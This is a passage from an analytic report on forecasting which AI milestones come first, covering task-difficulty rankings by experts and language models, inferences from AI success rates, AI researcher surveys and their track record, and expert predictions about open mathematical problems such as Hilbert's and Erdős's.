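| Cloth | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| Linking | 63.8% | 75.6% |

In 21 of the 28 pairs of scenes, the scene that was harder for people was also harder for the model, and the correlation across the eight scenes is 0.52. Most of the exceptions involve two scenes. Rolling and sliding was the easiest for people but only the fourth easiest for the model, and linking was the hardest for people but in the middle for the model.

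The same pattern appears clip by clip. The majority of people and the majority of V-JEPA2's eight trained versions gave different answers on 26.4% of clips, whereas two random halves of the people differed on 4.8%. Li and colleagues also tested two other models. Of the clips that either people or a given model got wrong, both got about 26% wrong on average. For two different models the overlap was 41%, so here too the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. These are specialised video systems with a small classifier trained on similar clips, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

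When a list spans several kinds of task, it is therefore safer to ask experts to order the tasks within each kind separately and to use AI results to place the kinds relative to each other. In the invented example, testing the model on one arithmetic puzzle and one maze would show that the mazes belong at the hard end. An expert's ordering can then place the remaining puzzles and mazes. This works only if AI systems can already do some tasks of each kind. If they can do none of a kind, the forecaster has to guess where that kind belongs, and a wrong guess misplaces every task in it.

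### Ranking tasks with a language model

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask language models to rank tasks by difficulty. SaferAI, the organisation behind the Cybench study, needed such a ranking for its risk estimates. To produce them, it asks specialists questions such as how likely an attacker is to succeed using an AI system if a given task is the hardest that the system can reliably solve. The question makes sense only if the tasks are ranked, and most benchmarks don't have measured human times that could be used to rank them.

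Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have a language model rank the tasks in three ways:

1. The model scores each task on its own, for example from 0 to 100, after seeing examples of easy and hard tasks.
2. The model reads the whole list and picks the easiest task, then the easiest of those left, and so on.
3. The model does the same from the other end, always picking the hardest task left.

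A Borda count merges the three rankings. Experts then rank the tasks by hand, and the researchers compare the experts' ranking with the merged one, using a measure such as Kendall's W. They report a high correlation and take it as a sign that the merged ranking is accurate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the procedure on BountyBench, a set of 40 real security flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The size of the reward was an unreliable guide to difficulty. They added a fourth ranking, in which the model estimates how long each task would take a person, and asked one security expert to rank some of the tasks as a check. The four rankings of 40 tasks take fewer than 160 answers from the model, which costs very little.

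The merged ranking is less reliable than one made from four independent rankings, because the four used here all come from a language model reading the same descriptions. If the model misinterprets a task, it may misplace that task in all four.

Kendall's W is also easy to misread when there are only two rankings, because it then equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.5, and a W of 0.75 means a correlation of only 0.5.

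A more serious problem is the choice of reference solver. Murray and colleagues define a task's difficulty by the success rate of a representative sample of AI models, and they assume that a system that solves a hard task also solves the easier ones. But they check the ranking against human experts, and one of the four BountyBench rankings is an estimate of human working time. A ranking can pass that check and still put the tasks in the wrong order for AI systems. A more relevant test would be whether the tasks that AI systems solve are mostly ranked as easy, as they are on Cybench.

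### How accurate are the models' judgments?

Exam questions allow a better test because thousands of candidates have answered them. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 questions from the USMLE, the American licensing exam for doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the equivalent for physician assistants. Six publicly downloadable models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 and also picked which of two questions would be harder for the candidates. Each question was in about 40 comparisons, and the models made every comparison twice, with the question order reversed the second time. A Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into difficulty scores.

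The table shows the rank correlations with real difficulty on the larger part of each question set.

| Judge | USMLE: one rating | USMLE: 5 comparisons | USMLE: 40 comparisons | PANCE: one rating | PANCE: 5 comparisons | PANCE: 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
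| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.342 | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.318 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.246 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

Kolesnikova and colleagues had found no study that tested ratings and comparisons separately on the same measure. This study does, though with models as the judges, and comparisons did better than ratings in eleven of twelve cases. However, making 40 comparisons per question takes about 40 answers from the model, while a rating takes one. With only five comparisons per question, all six models still did better by comparing than by rating on the USMLE, but only three did on the PANCE. Comparing seems to help, but part of the gain comes from asking more often.

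Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most judges about 95% of the accuracy they reached with 40. More comparisons didn't make a weak judge accurate. Gemma 3's score rose only from 0.158 to 0.174 on the USMLE and stayed near 0.06 on the PANCE. Yet it was one of the more consistent judges, giving the same answer for over 80% of pairs whichever question came first, so a forecaster who chose a model for its consistency could easily have picked it.

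The choice of model mattered more than the format. Claude Opus 5, a more capable commercial model, rated each question once. On questions set aside for a final test, its ratings had correlations of 0.443 for the USMLE and 0.488 for the PANCE. The best combination of signals from the smaller models, fitted to real exam results, reached 0.447 and 0.494, but these differences are well within the margin of error.

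A judge with a correlation of this size puts roughly two out of three pairs of questions in the right order. Gemma 4, the best of the six judges, got about 64% of its pairs right, and over 80% when the two questions were very far apart in difficulty. The ten medical school teachers in the Angoff study had a correlation of 0.44, so the best models may be about as good as human experts on this kind of material. But the teachers judged different questions for different students, and a fair comparison would use the same questions and students for both.

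The difficulty of medical exam questions may also be unusually hard to predict. Question writers follow rules against long-winded questions and accidental clues, which removes many of the visible signs of difficulty. In a 2024 competition on the same USMLE questions, the best system's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with actual difficulty, and predicting the average difficulty for every question would have ranked 16th out of 43 entries.

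Models can do far better on other material. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a study of 5,170 mathematics and reading questions for American primary schools. The researchers in that study worked with groups of experts to develop lists of features, then had a language model rate each question on them. A statistical model predicted difficulty from the ratings, with correlations as high as 0.87. Questions for children between about 5 and 11 probably differ much more in difficulty than questions for people about to become doctors, which would help explain the gap.

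### Can a model learn what makes questions hard?

In their second study, Xiong and colleagues tried to teach the models. They gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions from each exam, along with their real difficulty, and had it write a guide to what makes such questions hard. The guides attributed difficulty to misleading clues and to wrong options nearly as plausible as the right one, not to the length of a question or the number of options. Questions were easier when all the clues pointed towards one typical feature of a disease.

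Twelve models then rated new questions with and without the guide. They clearly used it, since eleven of them referred to its difficulty bands in at least 82% of their explanations. With it, they spread their ratings more widely and were usually better at placing questions in the right broad band, but not consistently better at ranking them. When seven of the models compared pairs of questions, the guide helped some and not others, and it made their answers depend more on which question came first.

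Bejar's attempt to train test developers using real results was also disappointing. A forecaster can use known results to correct the spread of a model's estimates, but shouldn't expect this to improve their order.

### Does a model judge by its own difficulty?

A model asked how hard a question is for people might instead report how hard the question is for the model itself, much as exam judges tend to overrate the difficulty of questions they can't answer. To gather evidence on this, Xiong and colleagues gave 13 models the exams and recorded whether each answer was correct and how much probability the model assigned to the correct option.

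That probability was a fair guide to how hard the questions were for people. Its best correlations with human difficulty were 0.327 for the USMLE and 0.386 for the PANCE, compared with about 0.27 for whether the models answered correctly. The best judge reached 0.424 and 0.439 respectively, so the best judgments reflected something beyond how hard the questions were for models. Adding the models' own results to the judgments raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be chance.

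The largest models' exam answers weren't always the best signals of difficulty, probably because a model that answers nearly every question correctly and confidently provides little information about which ones people find hard. Telling such a model to pretend to be a weaker student doesn't reliably help. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of more than 20 models in which the strongest were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge.

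If the forecast is about AI systems, a model that judges a task's difficulty by its own ability uses the right solver as its reference, or at least a closer one than a human expert would use. But the forecaster can then usually have the model attempt the task and look at the result.

### Low cost and shared errors

Human experts are hard to recruit. For their cybersecurity panel, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists and recruited nine. Just one of their nine risk models required 50 estimates from each specialist over two rounds, a process that takes weeks or months. A language model can produce thousands of judgments in a day. Exam boards can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, which keeps their questions secret. The same approach would be useful for descriptions of dangerous tasks.

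Despite the saving, additional answers from language models may add less information than additional experts would, because one model playing five roles doesn't amount to five independent experts. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds and compared its estimates with those of the human panel. The two gave similar probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. The gap between the model's and the panel's estimates of total risk grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The model also gave narrower ranges than the humans did, especially for the most capable AI systems, so its stated confidence seemed highest where there was least evidence.

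A model may also share the errors of human experts, because it learned from what they wrote. A model trained on mathematics textbooks and teachers' discussions could well repeat the mistake of the teachers in Nathan and Koedinger's study, who ranked equations as easier than worded problems. Only a check against students' results would reveal the error, because a panel of teachers would give the same wrong order.

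For this reason, a forecaster shouldn't treat a language model's judgments as independent of her experts' until she has compared both with measured results. A model is more useful for work that experts would not have done anyway, such as roughly sorting a thousand tasks so that experts can concentrate on fifty. It can also help find pairs of tasks that may be worth a second look because the model and the panel rank them differently.

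### Inferring human time from AI results

BRIDGE, a method published in 2026, uses AI systems' performance on tasks to infer how long those tasks take people, without asking anyone for a judgment.

METR's formula shows how such an inference can work. Its simplest form, P = h / (h + t), gives the task's length t from the system's time horizon h and its success rate P:

t = h · (1 − P) / P

If a system with a horizon of 60 minutes succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, P is 0.25 and the task should take a person 60 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 180 minutes. This estimate is very rough, since one success would have given 420 minutes and three would have given 100. Results from many systems make it more precise. A statistical model can use all the successes and failures together to estimate a difficulty score for every task, and measured human times for a few tasks provide the conversion from scores to hours.

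Using AI results to estimate task difficulty could save a great deal of money, because those results exist for many benchmarks on which nobody has timed people. It could also expose mistakes in estimated times, such as those for a METR task whose easy version was listed at 18 hours and whose hard version was listed at 10. If AI systems succeed more often on the easy version, the 18-hour estimate is suspect.

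The conversion can fail when the new tasks differ in kind from the timed ones. In the invented puzzle example, someone who had timed people only on arithmetic would find that every extra 100 tokens of reasoning corresponds to ten more seconds of human time. They would then predict that a maze that takes the model 700 tokens takes a person 100 seconds, when it actually takes 20. The method therefore needs human times for every kind of task it covers.

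Inferred times also can't serve as independent evidence that longer tasks are harder for AI systems, because the method assumes this. They are least informative about the tasks that matter most for a forecast. Suppose a system with a 12-hour horizon fails all eight attempts at a task. By the same formula, the task is unlikely to take a person less than about 26 hours, but the result can't distinguish a task that takes 30 hours from one that takes ten years.

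## Surveys of AI researchers on which milestones come first

Forecasters have to rely on people's judgment for tasks that every AI system still fails. In the largest surveys, AI researchers estimate when each of a few dozen milestones will become feasible, and the ordering comes from sorting the milestones by date. In 2016, for example, researchers expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 3.6 years, one that folds laundry as fast as a shop employee in 5.6, and one that matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 33.8.

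When a milestone is reached depends on effort as well as difficulty, as in the earlier parish register example. The 2023 survey reduces the influence of effort by counting a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Respondents therefore don't have to predict whether anyone will do the final work, but they still have to guess how many years of earlier work each problem will attract.

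### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first. Her team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied. For each of 32 milestones, at least 24 respondents estimated when AI would reach it.

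The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues added four venues for the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and paid respondents $50. They received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached. They kept the 32 earlier milestones, some slightly reworded, and added seven. Each respondent estimated when four of the milestones would be reached, so each milestone received about 250 estimates.

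AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the invitation went to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% replied. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a general worry that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in 2023 and found no sign of a large effect. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform people. But researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as researchers in general. Staff at the leading AI companies may know most about which milestones are close, but according to Portfolio,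 these companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey too, because they publish less at these venues than they used to.

### From three answers to one date

The surveys ask about each milestone in one of two ways. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each respondent provides three points, each a date and a probability.

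Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, which covers only future dates and has a long tail for people who think a milestone might take a very long time. Suppose someone answers 5, 15 and 40 years for the three probabilities. One curve that comes close is

P(feasible within t years) = 1 − (1 + t/9) · e^(−t/9)

The fitted gamma curve gives 11% at 5 years, 50% at 15 and 94% at 40. It misses the last answer slightly because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and can't match every set of three points exactly. The fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest total squared error.

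The last step is to average the respondents' curves. The group's date for a milestone is the year in which the mean of their probabilities reaches 50%. This date can differ from the middle respondent's. If three people give a milestone an 80%, 60% and 10% chance of arriving within ten years, the mean is 50%, so the group's date is ten years away, even though two of the three expect the milestone sooner.

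The procedure is reasonable for estimating dates but inefficient for ordering milestones. Each respondent sees only a few milestones, so different people estimate the dates for poker and laundry, and an optimist's date for one may be compared with a pessimist's date for the other. Thurstone's argument for comparisons applies here because a respondent's general optimism cancels out when she compares two milestones herself.

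Suppose respondents typically differ from the group by a factor of 2.7 and about 36 people date each milestone, as in 2016. The typical error in the ratio of two milestones' dates is then about 24%. Researchers put simple Python programming 8.2 years away and beating professional testers at all Atari games 8.8 years away. Those dates are only 7% apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. Other milestones were also close together, with at least half of the 32 dated between 8 and 12 years away. With 250 estimates per milestone, as in 2023, the typical error falls to about 9%.

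Forecasters could also use the 2023 survey responses, which Grace and colleagues have published in anonymised form, to rank the milestones. Each person who dated four milestones put six pairs in order. That makes roughly 14,600 comparisons, or an average of about 20 for each possible pair among the 39 milestones, which is plenty to fit a Bradley–Terry model.

### Eight milestones and their outcomes

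The first survey is more than ten years old, so part of its ordering of milestones can now be tested. Because the papers don't specify who decides when a milestone has been met, the test has to rely on public demonstrations.

Two milestones came in 2019, when Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft 2. In 2020 DeepMind reported that its program Agent57 had beaten a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. By 2021 OpenAI's Codex was writing short Python programs from descriptions, and in 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark in a high-school American history exam that includes essays. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics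 competition, where the best human score was 90.

Two other milestones took longer than researchers expected. In early 2023 a team at the Australian National University found that AI programs were still far worse than people at new physics puzzles built in the game Angry Birds. Grace and colleagues, reporting on the 2023 survey, still treated folding laundry as a task that would require substantial progress in robotics.

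| Milestone, in the order forecast in 2016 | Forecast | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 3.0 years (2019) | Not by early 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 years (2020) | July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not by late 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 6.0 years (2022) | October 2019, on a lenient reading |
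| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 years (2024) | July 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | March 2020 |
| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | 9.6 years (2026) | March 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 years (2050) | November 2025 |

Eight milestones make 28 pairs. The dates don't settle the order of four pairs, such as laundry and the Putnam competition. Researchers ordered 15 of the other 24 correctly (63%). A random ordering would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

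However, eight of the nine wrong pairs involve Angry Birds or laundry, the two milestones that depend on predicting how physical objects will behave. Among the other six milestones, researchers ordered 14 of the 15 pairs correctly, and the exception is Python and Atari, whose dates were too close for their order to be meaningful. This pattern resembles the one in the puzzle study by Wang and colleagues, but it is only suggestive, because someone who groups the milestones after seeing the outcomes can easily find such a pattern.

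Researchers predicted the order of the milestones much more accurately than the dates. They expected the Putnam competition to come last of the eight. It did come last among those with a documented date, but 25 years earlier than they expected.

### How wording changes the verdict

Most of these verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the milestone. The StarCraft milestone requires a program that beats the best human players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, which isn't the same as beating the best, and it received lists of units and their positions instead of video. If StarCraft counts as still open, 11 pairs are right and 11 are wrong, so this one milestone determines whether the predicted order did modestly better than chance or no better.

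The Atari milestones show how much a limit on training can matter. Agent57 played far more than any person could in a lifetime. A separate milestone requires a program to beat novices at half the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. Researchers in 2016 expected this milestone first, in 6.6 years, compared with 8.8 years for beating professional testers at every game. Yet after the 2023 survey, three years after Agent57, Grace and colleagues still said the 20-minute milestone would take substantial progress.

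Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, before the first survey went out. The Go milestone therefore requires a program to win after training on only as many games as a top player has played. Respondents were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games and Lee about 50,000, and they estimated that this milestone was 17.6 years away. A forecaster who shortens it to "beat the best Go players" would be applying that estimate to something machines had already done.

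The definition of "feasible" also makes it hard to tell when a milestone was reached. A milestone counts as feasible once a top laboratory could reach it within a year, even if none has tried. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest date at which the milestone could have become feasible. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that a task is infeasible when nobody has a reason to attempt it, which may well be true of mastering Go with only as much practice as human players get.

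Grace and colleagues kept all the original milestones in the later surveys rather than judge for themselves which had been achieved. This makes the surveys easy to compare, but some respondents may have had to estimate when a machine would do something they thought one had already done.

Researchers disagree on such questions even when they are given an explicit definition. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% thought it already existed, and 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but anyone who uses milestones this broad is likely to find similar disagreement.

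### When researchers revise the order

The later surveys also show whether researchers keep the same ordering over time. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved 21 of the 32 original milestones earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of only one year.

Between 2016 and 2023, one milestone went from being expected before four others to being expected after them. To reach it, a machine must work out the physical laws of a virtual world by experimenting in it, and then write them down as equations. In 2016 researchers expected this in 14.8 years, sooner than translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text (16.6), mastering Go with human amounts of training (17.6), writing a bestseller (33) and succeeding at the Putnam competition (33.8). In 2023 they expected it in 12 years and the other four within ten.

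(The 2023 paper is slightly inconsistent here. It states that all but four tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and then lists six that would take longer, including this one.)

### Where respondents disagree

The two question formats produce different answers, even though both elicit points on the same curve. In 2023, respondents who received fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while those who received fixed years put the same chance on it happening within 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

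This difference makes any precise date unreliable, but it may have little effect on the order of milestones. If asking about fixed years doubles the expected wait for every milestone, the order stays the same. But fixed years provide less information about milestones expected soon. Someone who expects one milestone in three years and another in five can only give both a high probability of happening within ten. The year in which each curve reaches 50% then depends partly on the gamma formula.

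Respondents' dates also varied widely by region. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this in 74. By 2023, the gap between Asia and all other regions combined was down to 11 years. Grace and colleagues also give regional dates for automating occupations, in years from 2016.

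| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

Europeans and North Americans put all five milestones in the table in the same order. Respondents from Asia disagreed with them on only two of the ten pairs, one of them by a margin of 0.2 years. The regions therefore agreed far more on the order of the milestones than on their dates. However, most of the dates in the table are far apart, and the regions might agree much less on the order of the many milestones that researchers expected in about ten years.

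Differences between fields look small by comparison. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked roboticists and AI experts almost the same question about when machines would outperform people at all tasks. The roboticists' median date was 2065 and the AI experts' was 2061, both within eight years of the machine learning researchers' date. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the whole sample wherever Grace and colleagues checked. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted respondents' dates.

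Many respondents don't think they disagree much with other AI researchers. The 2023 survey asked 671 of them how much their view on machines outperforming people differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% chose "not much" while 10% chose "a lot".

### All tasks and all occupations

Two questions in the surveys happen to test whether respondents' forecasts are consistent, and the group's forecasts are inconsistent. The surveys asked most respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

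In every survey, researchers have predicted that full automation of occupations will arrive decades after high-level machine intelligence. It should arrive no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do the tasks that make up any occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
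| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents have to consider four specific jobs and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated, and thinking through examples may change their answers. Some respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignore the instruction and estimate when the technology will be adopted.

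The regional dates are evidence that physical work is not the whole explanation. AI researchers work mostly at a computer, yet respondents from Asia expected automating their job to take 109 years, and expected machines to do every task better than people in only 30. Respondents from North America estimated 124 and 74 years. Respondents from Asia even expected AI researchers' work to be automated five years later than all occupations, which include AI research, although that difference may be noise.

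Perhaps people can more easily imagine a machine doing any given task than replacing a colleague. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to predict the automation of their own profession. In 2023, when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics.

The wording effect can change the order of a list that mixes tasks with occupations. The summary of the 2016 survey lists 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon. The survey asked about the book as a task and surgery as an occupation. Asking about occupations seems to make the dates decades later, so these two dates don't show which milestone researchers thought was harder. A forecaster should rank milestones against each other only when the survey asked about them in the same format.

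The contradiction also affects how to report the dates. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pools the answers to the two questions and recommends reporting two points of the combined distribution instead of a single median. By this measure, researchers think it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. This summarizes the group's beliefs more fairly, but averaging the two contradictory answers doesn't make either one correct.

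### Asking what machines can do today

Researchers can avoid dates by asking experts which tasks machines could already take over. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields about tasks from 70 occupations in O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each job. The experts rated each task from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today), or answered "unsure".

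The questions require no forecasting, and every expert used the same scale, but the resulting ordering is coarse. Duckworth and colleagues combined the 4,599 ratings with a statistical method that gives more weight to experts who agree more with the others. They then rounded the results to the nearest half, which leaves only seven possible levels, so many tasks are bound to tie. Tasks rated "not automatable today" may be two years from automation or fifty.

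To cover work that no expert had rated, they trained a model to predict ratings from the skills, knowledge and abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. The model scored 2,067 work activities. Cutting fabrics (3.93) and routing mail (3.82) were near the top of the scale. Averaged by occupation, the scores were 2.93 for air traffic controllers and 1.71 for preschool teachers.

The best version of the model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating for 64.5% of activities. Always predicting the average rating did so for 57.5%, and two of the more conventional models did worse. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from the ratings being close together, just as judges can seem accurate on an exam whose questions are all about equally hard.

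The model also distinguishes poorly between tasks within a job, because each task is described by the skills of its whole occupation. A surgeon's paperwork and operations start with identical descriptions, and their scores differ only because O*NET groups them with different tasks from other occupations.

More importantly, the 64.5% measures only agreement with experts. Nobody checked whether machines could do the tasks. Later events could at least contradict the predictions in the 2016 survey, whereas a model trained on expert ratings will reproduce any mistake the experts share, and the mistake will be scored as correct.

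Experts may also have meant different things by their ratings. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* points out that much of the research doesn't distinguish between a machine that does a whole task, one that makes a worker faster, and one that lets a less skilled person do the work. The middle of Duckworth and colleagues' scale mentions a human who is "still needed", but doesn't specify for what. An expert could choose 3 while picturing a clerk who checks the output, and another could choose 3 while picturing a clerk who does the difficult tenth of the job.

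AI experts may not know what a job involves, either. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) instead collects evaluations from people with experience of the job in question. The researchers turned away 13.7% of those who tried to take part because they lacked that experience. But the researchers had first used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. Workers never saw the tasks GPT-4 rejected, so they couldn't correct any that it rejected wrongly.

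## Open mathematical problems: experts' rankings compared with what was solved

In a lecture around 1919, the German mathematician David Hilbert reportedly ranked three unsolved problems by how long he expected them to remain unsolved. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He said nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, which means that it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

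Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, 13 years before Hilbert died. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved a much more general theorem. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for nearly 170 years, according to Scientific American, and can now only come last of the three. This order is the reverse of the one Hilbert predicted.

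The story is usually attributed to Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student and became a leading number theorist. Constance Reid made it widely known in her 1970 biography of Hilbert, half a century after the lecture, so the exact wording is doubtful. Hilbert's optimism at least fits another anecdote, retold in Derbyshire's *Prime Obsession* (2003). Hilbert supposedly spoke at the grave of a student whose proof of the Riemann hypothesis contained an error, told the mourners that the approach might still work, and began to explain the mathematics.

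An expert judging an exam question can look at the solution, but Hilbert could only judge how far the known methods seemed to be from the goal. A new method can change that distance suddenly. In 1929 Gelfond found one that proved a related number transcendental, and a year later Kuzmin extended it to 2^√2.

The reversal of Hilbert's ranking is weaker evidence against expert rankings than it seems. A random ranking of three problems has a one-in-six chance of being exactly backwards, and people repeat Hilbert's because it was. Even experts who order 80% of pairs correctly get 200 out of every 1,000 wrong, enough to supply many such anecdotes. Hilbert's confidence is a more serious problem than his ordering, since he treated as almost impossible something that happened within about eleven years. This case shows that a great mathematician can be badly overconfident about his own field, but not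 how often this happens. Estimating that requires rankings that experts wrote down in advance, including those that turned out to be right and drew no attention.

### Erdős's cash prizes

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems and offered cash prizes for hundreds of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. If the amounts measure difficulty, they are one expert's difficulty ratings over several decades.

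The prizes Erdős offered for solving his problems reflect more than difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the amounts as reflecting his view of a problem's importance, its difficulty, or both. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues the problems. The amounts probably also depended on how much money Erdős had at the time, and $100 was worth far more in 1950 than in 1990. He wasn't always consistent either, and his offer for one famous problem, about evenly spaced numbers in certain infinite sets, is recorded as both $3,000 and $5,000.

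The size of a prize can be a poor guide to how long a problem stays open. Chung, in *All Problems*, lists a $25 prize for a conjecture by Erdős and Stefan Burr on Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before a given pattern is unavoidable. The conjecture dates from the mid-1970s, and Choonbum Lee proved it about forty years later. Erdős paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for a theorem on evenly spaced numbers, which Szemerédi proved in 1975, 39 years after Erdős and Paul Turán had conjectured it. The second prize was 40 times the first, but the two problems stayed open for about the same time. The Erdős discrepancy problem, for which the American Mathematical Society (2015) records a prize of $500, stayed open about twice as long as either, until Terence Tao solved it in 2015.

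Erdős knew that he could misjudge a problem. In *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Chung paraphrases his warning that an innocent-looking problem may turn out to be a "marshmallow", which gives brief pleasure, or an "acorn", which needs deep new ideas. Erdős offered $1,000 for the simplest case of the sunflower problem, which asks how many sets of a given size one can collect before there must be three in which every pair shares exactly the same elements. He wrote of it, "I really do not see why this question is so difficult," and it was still open in August 2026.

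That remark suggests that Erdős based the prize on watching people fail. He raised some prizes after a problem had resisted attempts, as Lee also mentions in *The $25 problem*. He raised the prize for the Erdős–Faber–Lovász conjecture, which is about colouring networks, from $50 to $500. A raised prize partly reflects how long the problem has already lasted, so it will correlate with total time to solution even if Erdős had no foresight. A fair test would use the first amount he offered, or count only the years after he set the final one.

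Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the prizes with time to solution. Such a comparison would have few solved cases to draw on, at least from the years before AI systems began working on the problems. Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) reports that mathematicians had claimed only a handful of the prizes in the previous 20 years. The prizes may also have drawn attention to the problems with large rewards, which would lead to those being solved sooner than equally hard problems without a prize.

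### How FrontierMath's mathematicians rate problems

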